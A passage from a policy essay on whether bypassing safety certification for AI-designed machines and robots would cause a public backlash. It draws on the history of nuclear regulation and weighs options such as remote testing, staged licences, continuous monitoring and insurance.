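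### Arguments that a backlash would follow

Fermi 1, the Lake Erie reactor that the AEC approved despite its advisers' reservations, eventually had an accident. Longstreth and colleagues report that after several years of low-power testing, a problem with its sodium coolant melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies. They think similar minor incidents could set the industry back today, because the accident inspired the book *We Almost Lost Detroit* even though no radiation escaped. But the accident happened in 1966, and utilities ordered record numbers of reactors in the years that followed, which weakens the example.

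Longstreth and colleagues make a better argument, which is that most start-ups will fail, and one that faces bankruptcy unless it can demonstrate something has little to lose by taking a bigger risk. The makers most eager to skip a check may therefore be the most likely to have an accident, which would make the 1% in the example too low.

Hanson (2025) argues in *A Sustainable Nuclear Future Requires Transparent Regulation* that the main loss when DOE approves reactors instead of the NRC is openness. The NRC publishes its technical documents and lets the public challenge its findings. Hanson sees no reason for DOE to be faster if it is just as rigorous, or for the public to trust it if it is less rigorous. He also expects American exports to suffer, because foreign regulators value the NRC's published reviews, which help American companies win orders even when rivals offer better financial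 terms. Trump fired Hanson from the NRC in 2025, so he is hardly neutral, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

Distrust can slow a technology without any new rule. The US National Academies note that a reputation for controversy makes public and private investment harder to secure. Fairley warns in *Are pro-nuclear politics a threat to public safety?* that regulators who mishandle the present rush could squander the public support nuclear power has regained. Guerra and Khlaaf fear an "irreversible distrust", which is probably too strong, given how many countries have been undoing their nuclear bans. None of these writers has measured how much an accident would cost.

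### Arguments that it would not

A backlash may stay within one industry. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of nuclear power. Someone told in 1978 that the United States would build no new reactors until 2023 might have expected a war or an economic collapse, yet the economy kept growing, driven by other industries. An AI-driven boom would involve many kinds of machine, so it could lose one and continue. The damage would be greater if all the others needed that machine, as they would a source of power.

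A slowdown may also stay within one country. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) notes that some countries embraced nuclear power while others rejected it or made it too expensive to build. Chinese firms are deploying robots quickly with government support. According to MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, Zhao Yuli of the Chinese company Galbot told a summit in Singapore that Beijing was prioritizing large-scale deployment. MLex also reports that Galbot already has humanoid robots in shops, warehouses and pharmacies. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in industrial growth even if they lost the race to build advanced AI. The record after Chernobyl fits this idea, since growth in reactor building fell much less outside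 the democracies.

Research may be harder to move than factories. AI Impacts argues that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and that when regulation crushes such a cluster, it seldom re-forms abroad. As an example, it cites two experimental reactors in China that build on American and German work from the 1960s. If this is right, rival states could copy existing machines but would be slower to invent new ones. AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument rests partly on intuition.

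Fear of a rival may also make governments more forgiving of accidents. Congress kept Apollo's goal after three astronauts died, at a time when the Soviet Union was also trying to reach the Moon. But faulty hardware still takes time to fix. The Soviet Union had the same reason to hurry, yet it waited 18 months to fly another crew after Soyuz 1 crashed.

The most serious objection to the formula is that T leaves out machines that companies never build. Dave compares NuScale's $500 million with a suggested cost of $10 million, and a small company that can't raise the larger sum won't apply. If certification delays four in five products by three years and stops the rest, and a stopped product counts as a 30-year delay, the average delay rises from three years to 8.4 and the break-even risk rises from 31 points to 87. Nobody can count the products that companies gave up on, so this estimate could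 be far too high or too low.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal also calls it a myth that serious regulatory reform undermines safety and public confidence. It blames existing rules for a generation of stagnation, saying they "stifled innovation". Reform differs from bypass, however, because a quicker review by the usual regulator lowers T for everybody and still has someone outside the company check the design.

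### Nuclear power as a lesson for AI

In debates about AI policy, people often say that regulation killed nuclear power and could do the same to AI. An AI Impacts essay uses the same history to respond to writers who fear that a long halt to AI development would need a global police state. It argues that ordinary regulation held back reactors for about 50 years without one.

People also disagree about how much regulation raised the cost of nuclear power. In *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, the Breakthrough Institute complains that progressive supporters of nuclear power deny that regulation raised its cost much, while opponents say it did. Longstreth and colleagues blame market conditions as well as regulation.

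Their account of Vogtle, the Georgia plant with the newest large American reactors, suggests that a rule fixing the design early suits later copies of a machine much better than the first. The NRC licensed Vogtle's two new units under the single-step process, which was supposed to prevent changes late in construction. But these were the first American reactors of their type, and building them required 180 small design changes, each of which had to go through the NRC's amendment process.

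Nuclear power is a fair comparison for machines that AI designs, but less so for AI models. When American companies stopped building reactors, experienced workers and suppliers moved on, so loosening the rules later didn't bring the industry straight back. Machines that AI designs would still need factories, suppliers and sites. AI models might recover from a long pause more easily, because engineers can copy software and work on it from anywhere.

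### Between full certification and none

Makers could test new machines at remote sites before anyone certifies them. An accident there would harm fewer people and probably alarm fewer. The SL-1 reactor accident killed its crew in the Idaho desert, and the number of commercial reactors kept growing. The pilot reactors at Idaho National Laboratory follow the same approach. Robots need more ordinary surroundings to be tested in. The ride-hailing company Grab is trying out driverless vehicles and delivery robots in Singapore's Punggol district. These tests are realistic, but they put the public close to any failure.

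Regulators could also limit how many machines a maker puts into use at first. Grab's chief technology officer, Suthen Thomas Paradatheth, told the Singapore summit that the company gets its robots working in simulation, and then with a few machines, before it deploys hundreds. If a fault turns up at that stage, the company has far fewer machines to repair than Boeing had with the 737 MAX. But a small fleet is unlikely to reveal rare faults. If a fault occurs once in every 1,000 robot-years, running ten robots for a year has about a 1% chance of revealing it, compared with 63% for a thousand robots.

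Regulators can stage a licence by activity as well as by number. Radiant has applied to the NRC for permission to receive and load reactor fuel at a site in Tennessee. According to The Vanguard USA, fuelling and testing complete reactors there would require separate licences, so the company can start work before the NRC decides on those steps.

Continuous monitoring, in which the maker and the regulator keep collecting data after the machines enter service, might reveal some of the rarer faults. Speakers in Singapore preferred this to one-time certification alone, according to MLex. Without it, a machine can pass one review and then deteriorate, as the SL-1 reactor did for two years. Monitoring works only if somebody must act on the data, and it may be unclear who that is when a robot contains one company's AI, another's body and a third's chips. It also works only if companies report honestly,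 which Cruise did not do.

Insurance could make a maker pay for part of the risk it creates, since an insurer would charge more to cover an uncertified machine. But the policy would compensate people who were hurt, not other makers whose products sat idle after the accident. The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law that Congress amended in 1975, comes closer to addressing this problem for American nuclear reactors. Every reactor owner must contribute if an accident at any reactor causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants, although the law caps what the industry has to pay. An insurer would struggle to set a price for a new kind of robot with no accident record, and it might demand many of the tests that a regulator would have required.
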